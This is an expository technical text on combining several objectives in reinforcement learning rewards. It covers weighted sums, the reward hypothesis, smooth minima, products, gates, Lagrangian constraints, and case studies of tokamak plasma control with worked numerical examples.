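For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. It matters for other utility functions. If the owner judges a result by the smaller of the two yields, the options compare as follows:

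| Choice | Average yield (copper, zinc) | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper site | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Zinc site | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed site | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is best for an owner who cares about the long-run average, and the mixed site is best for one who needs both metals every time. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. The average matters if the employer lets early days make up for late ones, but each journey has to go well if the employer fines every late arrival.

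The agent doesn't need to choose at random if it can alternate within an episode. In an example adapted by Roijers and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking (1, 1) gives a return of (10, 10), while alternating between the other two gives (15.8, 14.2) in every episode. Alternating is better on both objectives whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. The hollow in the front therefore matters most for decisions the agent makes only once.

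Demanding balance in every episode makes learning harder, because the best next action can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. Roijers and colleagues consider an agent that can take either (4, 4) or (0, 5) as its last reward, and again judge the total by its smaller entry. If the agent already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), for a total of (7, 7). If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), for a total of (5, 5) rather than (9, 4). Standard algorithms assume that future value adds to past reward, so they can't choose correctly in both cases unless the state includes the running totals. Designers can also pursue balance with rules that score the worst-performing term or impose a limit.

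### The reward hypothesis

Weighted sums have limits, but some other scalar reward might still be able to express every goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can "be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. As Roijers and colleagues explain, the hypothesis allows for people having several objectives but implies that a designer can always convert them into one.

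"Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes a separate claim, about intelligence rather than goals. It argues that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities can all be understood as serving to maximise reward. This reward is a scalar, which the paper says can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

Vamplew and colleagues agreed that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others, but disputed the general claim. They pointed to the compromises that weighted sums miss, and argued that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total lacks the information to do so. They also argued that no scalar can represent some preferences, called lexicographic, in which one objective takes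 absolute priority and the other only breaks ties.

The mining example supports their criticism of weighted sums, but it does not rule out scalar rewards. The owner could give the agent one point for each tonne by which the smaller of the two running totals increases. Without discounting, these points add up to the smaller yield, which is what an owner who wants balance every time cares about. Shi and Knox defend linear rewards partly for a similar reason, because the designer can put any non-linearity into the quantities being added.

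The lexicographic objection depends on how finely answers are scored. If answers to a question were only right or wrong, the search bonus of at most 0.25 would never override correctness, so a weighted sum would express the absolute priority. But if answer scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, even a search bonus with a tiny coefficient will sometimes outweigh a difference in those scores.

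### Goals that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the agent's current state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on earlier events. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. No Markov reward based on position makes the four acceptable policies, one for each direction, better than all the others.

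A smaller example shows why. An agent visits two states and has to choose action A in one and action B in the other, in either order. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then A and B are both optimal in each state, so choosing A twice or B twice is also optimal, although the task forbids it. This happens because the reward cannot make the value of an action in one state depend on the choice in the other. Adding the earlier choice to the state solves the problem.

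Such tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make those policies the best. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no such reward. But random sets of policies are not typical of what designers want, so the results don't indicate how often the problem arises in practice.

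Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where the outcome of a gamble is a history, the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from event to event, can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

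- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B remains if both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event.

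Economists know the first four as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

The two kinds of mine owner violate different axioms. The owner who looks only at long-run averages violates independence. This owner is indifferent between the copper site and the zinc site because both have a utility of 0. Under independence, the owner should stay indifferent when each site is mixed equally with the zinc site. But a coin toss between copper and zinc has a utility of 5, while mixing zinc with itself just gives the zinc site, with a utility of 0. No scalar reward of this kind can express that preference, even if it can depend on the entire past.

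The owner who wants balance every time satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth, because already having (5, 0) reverses the preference between (4, 4) and (0, 5). Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. In this case, it only needs to depend on two running totals.

One can treat a violated axiom as a fault in the goal or as a counterexample to the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Incomparable values violate the completeness axiom. For example, a designer may have no view on how much justice is worth a given amount of mercy, which is different from considering the two amounts equally good.

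### What a designer can write down

A suitable reward can exist even if no one can write it down. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a small environment and either returns a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. In a test on a small grid, an agent trained on the algorithm's reward soon learned one of two policies the researchers had marked as acceptable. But the algorithm needs the acceptable policies and a complete description of the environment as input, and a designer who had both would have little left for the agent to discover. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

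Roijers and colleagues describe a planned railway line that would make transport more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. An economist could price the view from the fall in nearby house prices, so a scalar reward is possible in principle. But the decision-makers may find that price meaningless, and a committee may not agree on one. Roijers and colleagues add that weighing hypothetical trade-offs is often harder than choosing between real alternatives, which is why decision analysts usually present the alternatives first.

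To tune a weighted sum by hand, an engineer picks weights, trains an agent, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the weights until the result seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves engineers to guess at priorities that a government or a water board should set, and that nobody sees the policies the engineer never tried. Their example is a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first researchers to train a controller for it used a single reward that combined the two aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions with different settings and found some policies better than the original ones.

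## Combining terms without adding them

A weighted sum lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another. A designer who wants every term to be acceptable can use a different scalarisation (a rule that turns several terms into one number), or can take an aim out of the reward and state it as a limit. In the examples below, each term is a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the agent has met the target. The bounded error functions produce such scores.

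### The smooth minimum

The strictest rule would pay the agent its lowest score. But a plain minimum gives no credit for progress on any other term, and its slope jumps whenever a different term becomes the worst. The smooth minimum is a differentiable average dominated by the worst term:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ exp(axᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(axᵢ), with a below zero

Here xᵢ is the score on term i, wᵢ is its weight, and a sets how strongly low scores dominate. Suppose the scores are (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), with equal weights and a = −5. Since exp(−4.5) is 0.011 and exp(−0.5) is 0.607, the low score counts about 55 times as much as each high one, and the smooth minimum S is 0.13, while the mean is 0.63. Three scores of 0.6 give 0.6 under both rules, so this balanced result ranks above the unbalanced one under the smooth minimum but below it under the mean.

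With a = 0, the formula is an ordinary weighted mean. For the same three scores, it gives 0.48 at a = −1 and approaches the lowest score, 0.1, as a becomes more negative. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, used a = −5 because a weighted sum would have let their controller trade one objective for another. However, a strongly negative a weakens the learning signal for every term but the worst. According to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, this harms exploration.

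Raising a score can even lower the reward. If the first score rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and the others stay the same, S falls slightly, from 0.128 to 0.124. The high score had been pulling the average up a little, and its share shrinks faster than the score grows. With a = −5, this happens to any score more than 0.2 above S. The effect matters most when the worst term can't improve. If the third score is stuck at 0.1, an agent that lets the other two fall from 0.9 to 0.4 raises its reward from 0.13 to 0.19.

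A different formula avoids the problem. *STLCCP* (2023), a method for planning under formal specifications, uses the mellowmin, which for n scores and a positive k is

M = −(1/k) ln[(exp(−kx₁) + … + exp(−kxₙ))/n]

The mellowmin rises whenever any score rises, although high scores still affect it only weakly. With k = 5, the scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) give 0.31, and lowering the two high scores to 0.4 reduces this to 0.25.

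### Products of saturating terms

Multiplying the scores also favours balance. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to 0.081, while three scores of 0.6 multiply to 0.216. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), on flying a four-rotor drone, proposed the product because an agent trained on a sum may learn to ignore some objectives if others compensate for them.

Terms that are multiplied together have to be non-negative. Otherwise, penalties of −2 and −3 give a reward of 6, while two smaller penalties of −1 give only 1. Unlike in a sum, a constant weight on one term scales the whole product, so it doesn't change the priorities. A designer who wants one term to count more has to raise it to a higher power.

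Unlike the smooth minimum, a product of positive scores rises with every improvement, and the same percentage gain in any score raises it equally. It therefore penalizes imbalance less. The scores (1, 1, 0.25) have a product of 0.25, which beats the 0.22 from three scores of 0.6, whereas the smooth minimum with a = −5 gives 0.28 for the first set and 0.6 for the second. But a single score near zero makes improvements in the others count for little. If one score is 0.01, raising another from 0.5 to 0.9 adds at most 0.004 to the reward. Many mediocre scores have a similar effect, since ten scores of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. *Sim-Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (2023) uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, which would be 0.5 for those ten scores, and describes the result as a smooth version of the logical AND.

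Espinel-Ríos and colleagues compared a product with a quadratic cost on their simulated bacteria. Two strains of *E. coli* share a tank and the same glucose, and without control the faster-growing strain takes over. Each strain lacks one amino acid unless light switches on the gene for it, blue light for one strain and red for the other. The agent sets both light intensities once an hour for 18 hours. Its reward for an hour is

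β/(β + e₁²) × β/(β + e₂²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the concentrations of the two strains. The benchmark reward was the negative weighted sum of the squared errors.

The researchers tested four pairs of setpoints, ranging from 1 and 6 grams per litre to 3.5 each. For each pair they trained 12 versions of the product reward (three values of β and four ways of weighting the last hour against the earlier ones) and one benchmark, for a total of 52 set-ups. Training lasted up to 500 rounds of 500 simulated runs each. They ranked the set-ups by tracking error and by the area under the learning curve, then added the two ranks. The area is larger when learning is fast and steady.

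The benchmark reward ranked near the bottom for every pair of setpoints. It brought the strains fairly close to targets of 1 and 6 grams per litre, but when both targets were 3.5, the concentrations overshot, then undershot, and never settled. Product rewards given only for the last hour also did poorly, sometimes worse than the benchmark. When the targets moved up and down between 3 and 4 grams per litre, the product agent followed them, while the benchmark agent drifted far from them. The product agent also tracked its targets on average when the researchers randomly varied the starting conditions and two growth-related parameters, with a standard deviation of 7 per cent.

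Espinel-Ríos and colleagues attribute the advantage to how a product couples the two objectives, but the two rewards also differ in the shape of their terms. A sum of squares also favours balance, sometimes more than the product does. With β = 9, missing both setpoints by 3 gives a product of 0.25, while hitting one exactly and missing the other by 5 gives 0.26. The squared errors add up to 18 in the first case and 25 in the second, so the benchmark scores the balanced result higher. With β = 27, the product does too. A sum of the two saturating terms would have been a better control. The ranking also somewhat favours the product, which had 12 chances per setpoint pair while the benchmark had one.

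Products and smooth minima also discourage an agent from alternating between terms if the designer applies them at every step, as is usual. An agent that alternates between rewards of (3, 0) and (0, 3) gets a product of zero at every step, while one that always receives (1, 1) gets 1, even though alternating yields more of both terms over an episode.

### Gates and lexicographic order

With equal weights or powers, smooth minima and products treat all terms alike. A gate puts one term first and pays the other only to the extent that the agent satisfies the first:

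r = A + g(A) × B

A hard gate sets g to 1 if A reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise. *H²R* (2026) gives a language model that solves mathematics problems a reward of 0.6 for a correct answer, plus up to 0.4 for the intermediate steps, and nothing for a wrong answer. With a smooth gate, g rises gradually with A. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models, uses g(A) = A/(1 + exp(−A)), where A scores the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. This gate is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at a score of 0.5, and 0.73 for a fully correct answer, so it never reaches 1.

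In that reward, B includes penalties for cost and redundancy and a bonus for grounding the answer in evidence. When the answer is wrong, the closed gate cancels the penalties along with the bonus, so a wasteful search scores the same as a short one.

The rules can disagree about the same options. Suppose the heated room has one score for warmth and another for saving energy, with these invented values:

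| Way of running the room | Warmth | Saving | Sum | Smooth minimum, a = −5 | Product | Hard gate, warmth ≥ 0.8 | Smooth gate, g = warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the target | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Heat a little | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Leave the heating off | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

An agent rewarded with the sum leaves the heating off. With the smooth minimum or the product, it heats the room a little, because both weigh a poor energy score as heavily as a cold room. With either gate, it keeps the room at the target temperature.

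A hard gate stops the agent from collecting any of B while it neglects A. But an agent below the threshold learns nothing about B, and an agent that can trade A for B will tend to settle at the threshold, where a small disturbance closes the gate. A smooth gate gives a signal about B at every level of A, but it also gives a little of B's reward to an agent that neglects A. In the table, for example, half the reward for leaving the heating off comes from the energy score. *H²R* reports better accuracy with its hard gate than with a soft gate or none.

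In a lexicographic order, the second objective only breaks ties on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this as a series of eliminations. The procedure starts with all policies and keeps those whose return on the first objective is within a tolerance of the best. Among those, it keeps the ones within a tolerance of the best on the second objective, and so on. With a tolerance above zero, near-ties count as ties.

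Another way to create ties is to cap the first objective at a level that is good enough. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this with action values, the returns the agent can expect after taking each action. Suppose three actions have safety values of 9, 8 and 5 and speed values of 1, 4 and 10, and a safety value of 7 is enough. The capped safety values are 7, 7 and 5. The first two actions tie on safety, so the agent chooses the second, which has the higher speed value of the two. A plain sum would choose the third action.

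These methods are harder to train than a gate. With a cap, as with a requirement for balance in every episode, the best next action can depend on what the agent has already collected. *Urban Driving* therefore uses an approximation. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees and note that some fail to reach the goal.

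### Constraints and the Lagrangian

A constraint is a limit that the policy must respect, stated separately from the reward. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent and its environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to

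maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost over an episode, and d is the limit.

The usual method, as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes it, combines the two in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative. While λ stays fixed, λd is a constant, so the agent is simply maximising a weighted sum in which the cost has weight λ. After a round of training, the algorithm adjusts that weight:

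λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The weight rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls towards zero when the cost is below the limit. The step size η (eta) sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose a chemical reactor produces x tonnes an hour. Its output is worth 12x − x² points, so each extra tonne is worth less than the last. Its temperature is 50 + 10x degrees, and the limit is 80. For a given λ, the best throughput maximises 12x − x² − λ(50 + 10x − 80), which gives x = 6 − 5λ. With λ starting at 0 and η = 0.01, training proceeds as follows, assuming that the agent finds the best throughput in each round:

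| Round | λ | Throughput | Temperature | Excess | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 110.0 | 30.0 | +0.300 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 4.50 | 95.0 | 15.0 | +0.150 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 3.75 | 87.5 | 7.5 | +0.075 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 3.38 | 83.8 | 3.8 | +0.038 |
| Eventually | 0.600 | 3.00 | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm has found a weight of 0.6 points per degree. A designer who knew this number in advance could have used a weighted sum and got the same throughput. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, makes the same connection by treating a fixed penalty as the special case where the step size is zero.

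A bad step size can prevent the multiplier from settling. With η = 0.04, λ jumps from 0 to 1.2, which stops production and cools the reactor to 50 degrees. The next update returns λ to 0 and the temperature to 110, and the cycle repeats. Real training adds noise because the algorithm estimates the cost from sampled episodes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* therefore updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy. *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the cost over all episodes completed since the last update and changes the multiplier only after the policy has learned from those episodes.

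*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats adjusting the multiplier as a control problem, with the cost limit as the setpoint and the multiplier as the control input. The basic update only accumulates past error. Also responding to the current error and its rate of change, as a standard industrial controller does, can reduce the swings but adds settings to tune.

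### When a limit is easier to state than a weight

An engineer can look up the reactor's temperature limit on a data sheet, but not how many points a degree is worth. The limit also stays valid when conditions change. Suppose the weather adds 10 degrees to the reactor's temperature at every throughput. An agent retrained with a fixed weight of 0.6 still chooses 3 tonnes an hour, and the reactor reaches 90 degrees. With the constraint, retraining raises the multiplier to 0.8 and cuts throughput to 2 tonnes an hour, which brings the temperature back to 80.

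Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard it is to reach a stated target with each method. They trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. They tried 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The constrained method came that close with 15 of the same 20 values, used as step sizes. It reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty coefficient that came closest to the target. A finer search would probably have found a suitable coefficient, as the researchers acknowledge, but each attempt requires a full training run. The experiment used supervised learning, where the constraint is much easier to estimate than in reinforcement learning.

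A limit is harder to set when the cost has no natural unit. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that cost thresholds often need a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. This is plausible if the cost is something like a discounted count of near misses, because few people know what total to allow. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. For example, if electricity becomes slightly more expensive, the owner of the heated room wants to use slightly less of it, and a hard limit on energy would impose a threshold that the owner does not have.

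The designer can also choose which aim becomes the limit. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets a minimum level of task success and minimises effort while meeting it. An untrained agent fails the task, so the multiplier first puts more weight on success, and saving effort becomes important later. This suits the heated room, where only temperature has a target. The designer can limit the average temperature error to half a degree and minimise energy use within that limit.

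### What a limit on the average permits

The constant temperature that meets this limit with the least energy is 21.5 degrees, which takes 0.35 kilowatt-hours per quarter-hour. No fixed weight makes it the single best choice, because with absolute error the agent either heats to 22 degrees or leaves the heating off, depending on the weight. The only exception is the break-even weight, where those two options and every temperature in between are equally good.

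An agent could also meet the limit by keeping the room at 22 degrees in seven runs out of eight and leaving the heating off in the eighth, with the occupants at 18 degrees. The average error is half a degree and the average energy use is still 0.35 kilowatt-hours, so this policy and a steady 21.5 degrees are equally good solutions to the constrained problem.

The same gap is more serious when the cost measures danger. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy that meets a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode, although one episode in ten has a cost of 100. The multiplier can't correct this, because its update depends only on the average. According to the paper, the Lagrangian method with neural networks doesn't guarantee that even the average stays within the limit.

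Some problems need a stricter limit than one on average cost. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) constrains the probability of staying safe instead. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods that impose a limit at every step, so a cool hour can't offset a hot one. The survey also distinguishes methods that satisfy the limit only once training has converged from those that satisfy it during training. The reactor in the example reached 110 degrees in its first round, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous in a real reactor.

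## Plasma control in tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Physicists use tokamaks to study nuclear fusion as a source of electricity. Coils around the vessel produce part of the magnetic field, and an electric current through the plasma produces the rest. The controller adjusts the coil voltages to manage several quantities at once:

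- the plasma current, in thousands of amperes (kA)
- the position of the plasma in the vessel
- the shape of its boundary
- the X-points, where the boundary crosses itself
- the coil currents, which have to stay within the limits of the hardware

A plasma is called limited if it touches the wall, and diverted if its boundary has an X-point, because the magnetic field there directs the exhaust to a chosen part of the wall.

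Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better than round ones, but they are unstable. A small vertical displacement grows by itself within milliseconds, and if the controller fails to stop it, the plasma collapses in a disruption, which can damage the machine. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 disruptions in 251 discharges (single runs of the machine). Vertical displacement caused 77 per cent of the disruptions.

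In a conventional controller, one program estimates the plasma's boundary from magnetic sensors, and separate feedback loops correct its current, position and shape. These controllers usually work well, but engineers have to redo much of the design for each new plasma shape.

### Nineteen coils, 10,000 times a second

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these loops with a single policy on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy reads 92 magnetic measurements and the current targets, and sets the voltage of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. Training generally took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of a simulator running in parallel. The researchers then ran the policy on TCV without further adjustment.

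The reward compares each quantity with its target and turns the error into a score between 0 and 1, usually with a sigmoid. The boundary target consists of 32 points, whose errors are first merged into one. A smooth minimum or a geometric mean then combines the scores. One second of perfect control earns 100 points, and breaking a limit ends the episode with a large penalty.

TCV has no sensor that measures the plasma boundary directly, so the reward uses the simulated boundary, and the policy learns to produce the right shape from the raw magnetic signals.

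In a basic test on the machine, the policy controlled the plasma current with a root-mean-square error of 0.62 kA and the boundary with one of 0.75 centimetres (this measure gives large misses extra weight). The researchers considered 5 kA and 2 centimetres reasonable aims. The program that reconstructs the boundary after a discharge is typically accurate to about 1 centimetre, so the remaining boundary error was close to the limit of what it could measure. The same method produced tall plasmas, "snowflake" plasmas with two X-points close together, and two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, which it sustained for 200 milliseconds.

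Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible in the reward, so that the algorithm has room to find a solution. In one test they specified only position and current, and the agent chose a low, rounded plasma, which eliminates the vertical instability. This was a sensible solution to the stated problem, but it would not suit an experimenter who wanted a tall plasma and forgot to include the shape in the reward.

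### Tight and loose tolerances

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, tested how strict the scores should be. The original clipped sigmoid for the boundary had a good value of 0.005 and a bad value of 0.05, presumably in metres. The narrow version lowered them to 0 and 0.025. The two versions score a single error as follows:

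| Error | Original tolerance | Narrow tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

With the original tolerance, an agent gains no reward by reducing an error below 0.5 centimetres. With the narrow tolerance, it gains 0.17 by reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.2 centimetres, but it gets almost no guidance when the error is 5 or 10 centimetres.

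The first simulated task was to hold a plasma in the shape it already had. The researchers trained five agents on each reward and reported averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Narrowing the boundary tolerance cut the boundary error from 0.567 ± 0.221 to 0.201 ± 0.057 centimetres. The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is fairly reliable even with so few runs. The error in the plasma current, whose tolerance stayed the same, did not increase.

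The second task was harder. The agent had to create a snowflake with two X-points some distance apart and then bring them together. This time the researchers narrowed the tolerance for the X-points:

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Boundary error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tolerance | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Narrow from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |
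| Original, then more of the same | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Original, then narrow | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |

Training with the narrow tolerance from the start nearly doubled the X-point error. Training on the original reward first and then with the narrow tolerance more than halved the error, though the extra training alone accounts for part of that reduction. The error was still 47 per cent lower than in agents given the same extra training on the original reward, and the intervals for the two groups don't overlap.

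The evidence that narrowing from the start does harm is weaker, because its intervals overlap with those of the original reward on all three measures. However, the researchers also examined these agents' behaviour and found that they typically failed to bring in the second X-point at the right place.

Exploration explains the difference between the tasks. An agent holding a plasma starts at the target, where the narrow score is most informative, whereas an agent creating a snowflake must first find a second X-point by chance. That X-point will probably appear in the wrong place, where the narrow score is close to zero and barely changes.

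The smooth minimum makes this worse. Suppose the reward combines two equally weighted terms, one for the boundary and one for the X-point, with a = −5. The X-point is 5 centimetres off and scores 0.006. If the agent improves its boundary score from 0.5 to 0.7, the combined reward falls from 0.044 to 0.026. The reward therefore discourages a better boundary, even though one might have helped the agent find the right X-point.

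In the holding task, tightening the tolerance gradually did not clearly improve on the original. The researchers lowered the bad value from 0.1 to 0.025 over six million updates and got a boundary error of 0.490 ± 0.196 centimetres. They suggest that the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training, could not adapt fast enough to the changing reward. The stored experience it learned from also still contained the old rewards. The two-stage method changes the reward only once, after the agent has learned a workable policy.

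### The same rewards on the machine

The researchers then tested some of these controllers on TCV, with one discharge for each. All errors are in centimetres:

| Task and error measured | Controller | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding, boundary | Earlier controller | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Holding, boundary | Original tolerance, updated training | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Holding, boundary | Narrow tolerance | 0.178 | 0.863 |
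| Snowflake, X-points | Earlier controller | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| Snowflake, X-points | Tightened X-point tolerance | 0.27 | 1.74 |

In the holding task, the narrow tolerance halved the error in simulation, but on the machine its error was 0.165 centimetres larger than with the original tolerance. This is weak evidence because each tolerance was tested in only one discharge. The researchers explain that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter controller may have performed less well under that condition. The stricter controller's error was small at first and grew during the discharge.

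The tightened X-point reward carried over to the machine, at least partly. The error fell by about half compared with an earlier discharge (59.7 per cent in the paper's text, but 52 from its figures). Improvements in training may account for some of this drop, because no snowflake discharge used the updated training with the original tolerance. The plasma also disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over, when its vertical oscillations grew. The error is measured only up to the disruption, so a controller can have a low error and still lose the plasma.

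A tighter reward doesn't correct every lasting error. The TCV controllers tended to hold the plasma current slightly off its target, and a policy that receives only the present measurements has no information about how long an error has lasted. The researchers gave the policy the average error so far as an extra input. In a comparison of three simulated runs with this input and three without, the input considerably reduced the bias in the current but slightly increased the boundary errors.

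### Other machines, other rewards

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The controller's reward has three terms, which measure how far the plasma's boundary (on average), magnetic centre and X-point are from their targets. Each term uses the clipped sigmoid with a bad value of 8 centimetres, and a smooth minimum combines the three. Training episodes end if the shape is more than 16 centimetres off target.

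Across 11 discharges with the same target shape, the average boundary error was mostly below 1.2 centimetres, and the centre usually stayed within 0.7 centimetres of its target. The X-point was typically 0.4 centimetres off horizontally but 4 centimetres off vertically. The reward already penalizes a 4-centimetre error heavily, giving it a score of only 0.37. According to Subbotin and colleagues, the vertical error arises because the height of the X-point depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which their training did not control. A stricter reward could not have taught the agent to correct for this effect, because the simulated plasmas did not reproduce it.

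The simulator also affected how well the controllers worked. The researchers had trained their earlier controllers on simulated plasmas that cooled during each episode, and on the tokamak these controllers' errors grew when strong heating raised the plasma's pressure. For the next generation, the researchers kept the simulated temperature and density constant within each episode and varied them between episodes. The new controllers performed equally well at all the pressures tested. The paper describes the same reward for both generations.

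Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a DIII-D controller for targets that change during a discharge. The policy receives the target shape as an input, and during training the target switched every quarter of a second among 120 shapes from past experiments. The reward contains only the boundary and X-point terms. In simulation, the average boundary error was 2.01 centimetres on a shape outside the training set. On the most difficult target, with the X-point as far out as possible, the boundary and X-point errors were 5.21 and 8.21 centimetres, because the power supplies were near their limits. On the real machine, the policy carried out two shape changes, which the paper presents as a qualitative demonstration.

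The simulator can also be learned from data. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 832 past discharges to predict how the plasma in HL-3, a Chinese tokamak, responds. Their reward combines the errors in seven quantities and emphasises the largest error. The resulting policy controlled the real plasma for 400 milliseconds. In a shorter test, the researchers lowered the targets for two measures of the boundary's shape by 0.2, to 0.128 and 0.396. The policy, which had not trained on these targets, reached 0.131 and 0.423.

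For EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues used a reward with only one term. If Z is the plasma's height above or below the midplane, the reward at each step is the reduction in error since the previous step:

r(t) = |Z(t − 1)| − |Z(t)|

An episode ends if the plasma moves 5 centimetres from the midplane. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, so the errors in between would not matter. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return over a long run is

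|Z(0)| − (1 − γ)[ |Z(1)| + γ|Z(2)| + γ²|Z(3)| + … ]

The starting error is fixed, so the agent in effect minimises the discounted sum of absolute errors. It also has no incentive to end the episode early, because drifting to the limit incurs a penalty equal to the whole increase in error.

The policy controlled the plasma's height in more than ten real discharges. In seven that the researchers analysed, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, comparable to the conventional controller's, and it drove the coil less hard. No term in the reward encouraged low effort, so another training run might not reproduce this benefit.

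### Ramping up a plasma

Most of these controllers take over a plasma already in roughly the right form. Adishchev and colleagues trained one for an earlier and more varied part of a discharge on EAST, another Chinese tokamak. It starts with a small round plasma against the inner wall, raises the current and density, enlarges the plasma, and forms two X-points, all within 1.2 seconds. So far the controller has run only in simulation. It is meant to help engineers plan discharges, and the researchers say a conventional controller can be more accurate in real-time use.

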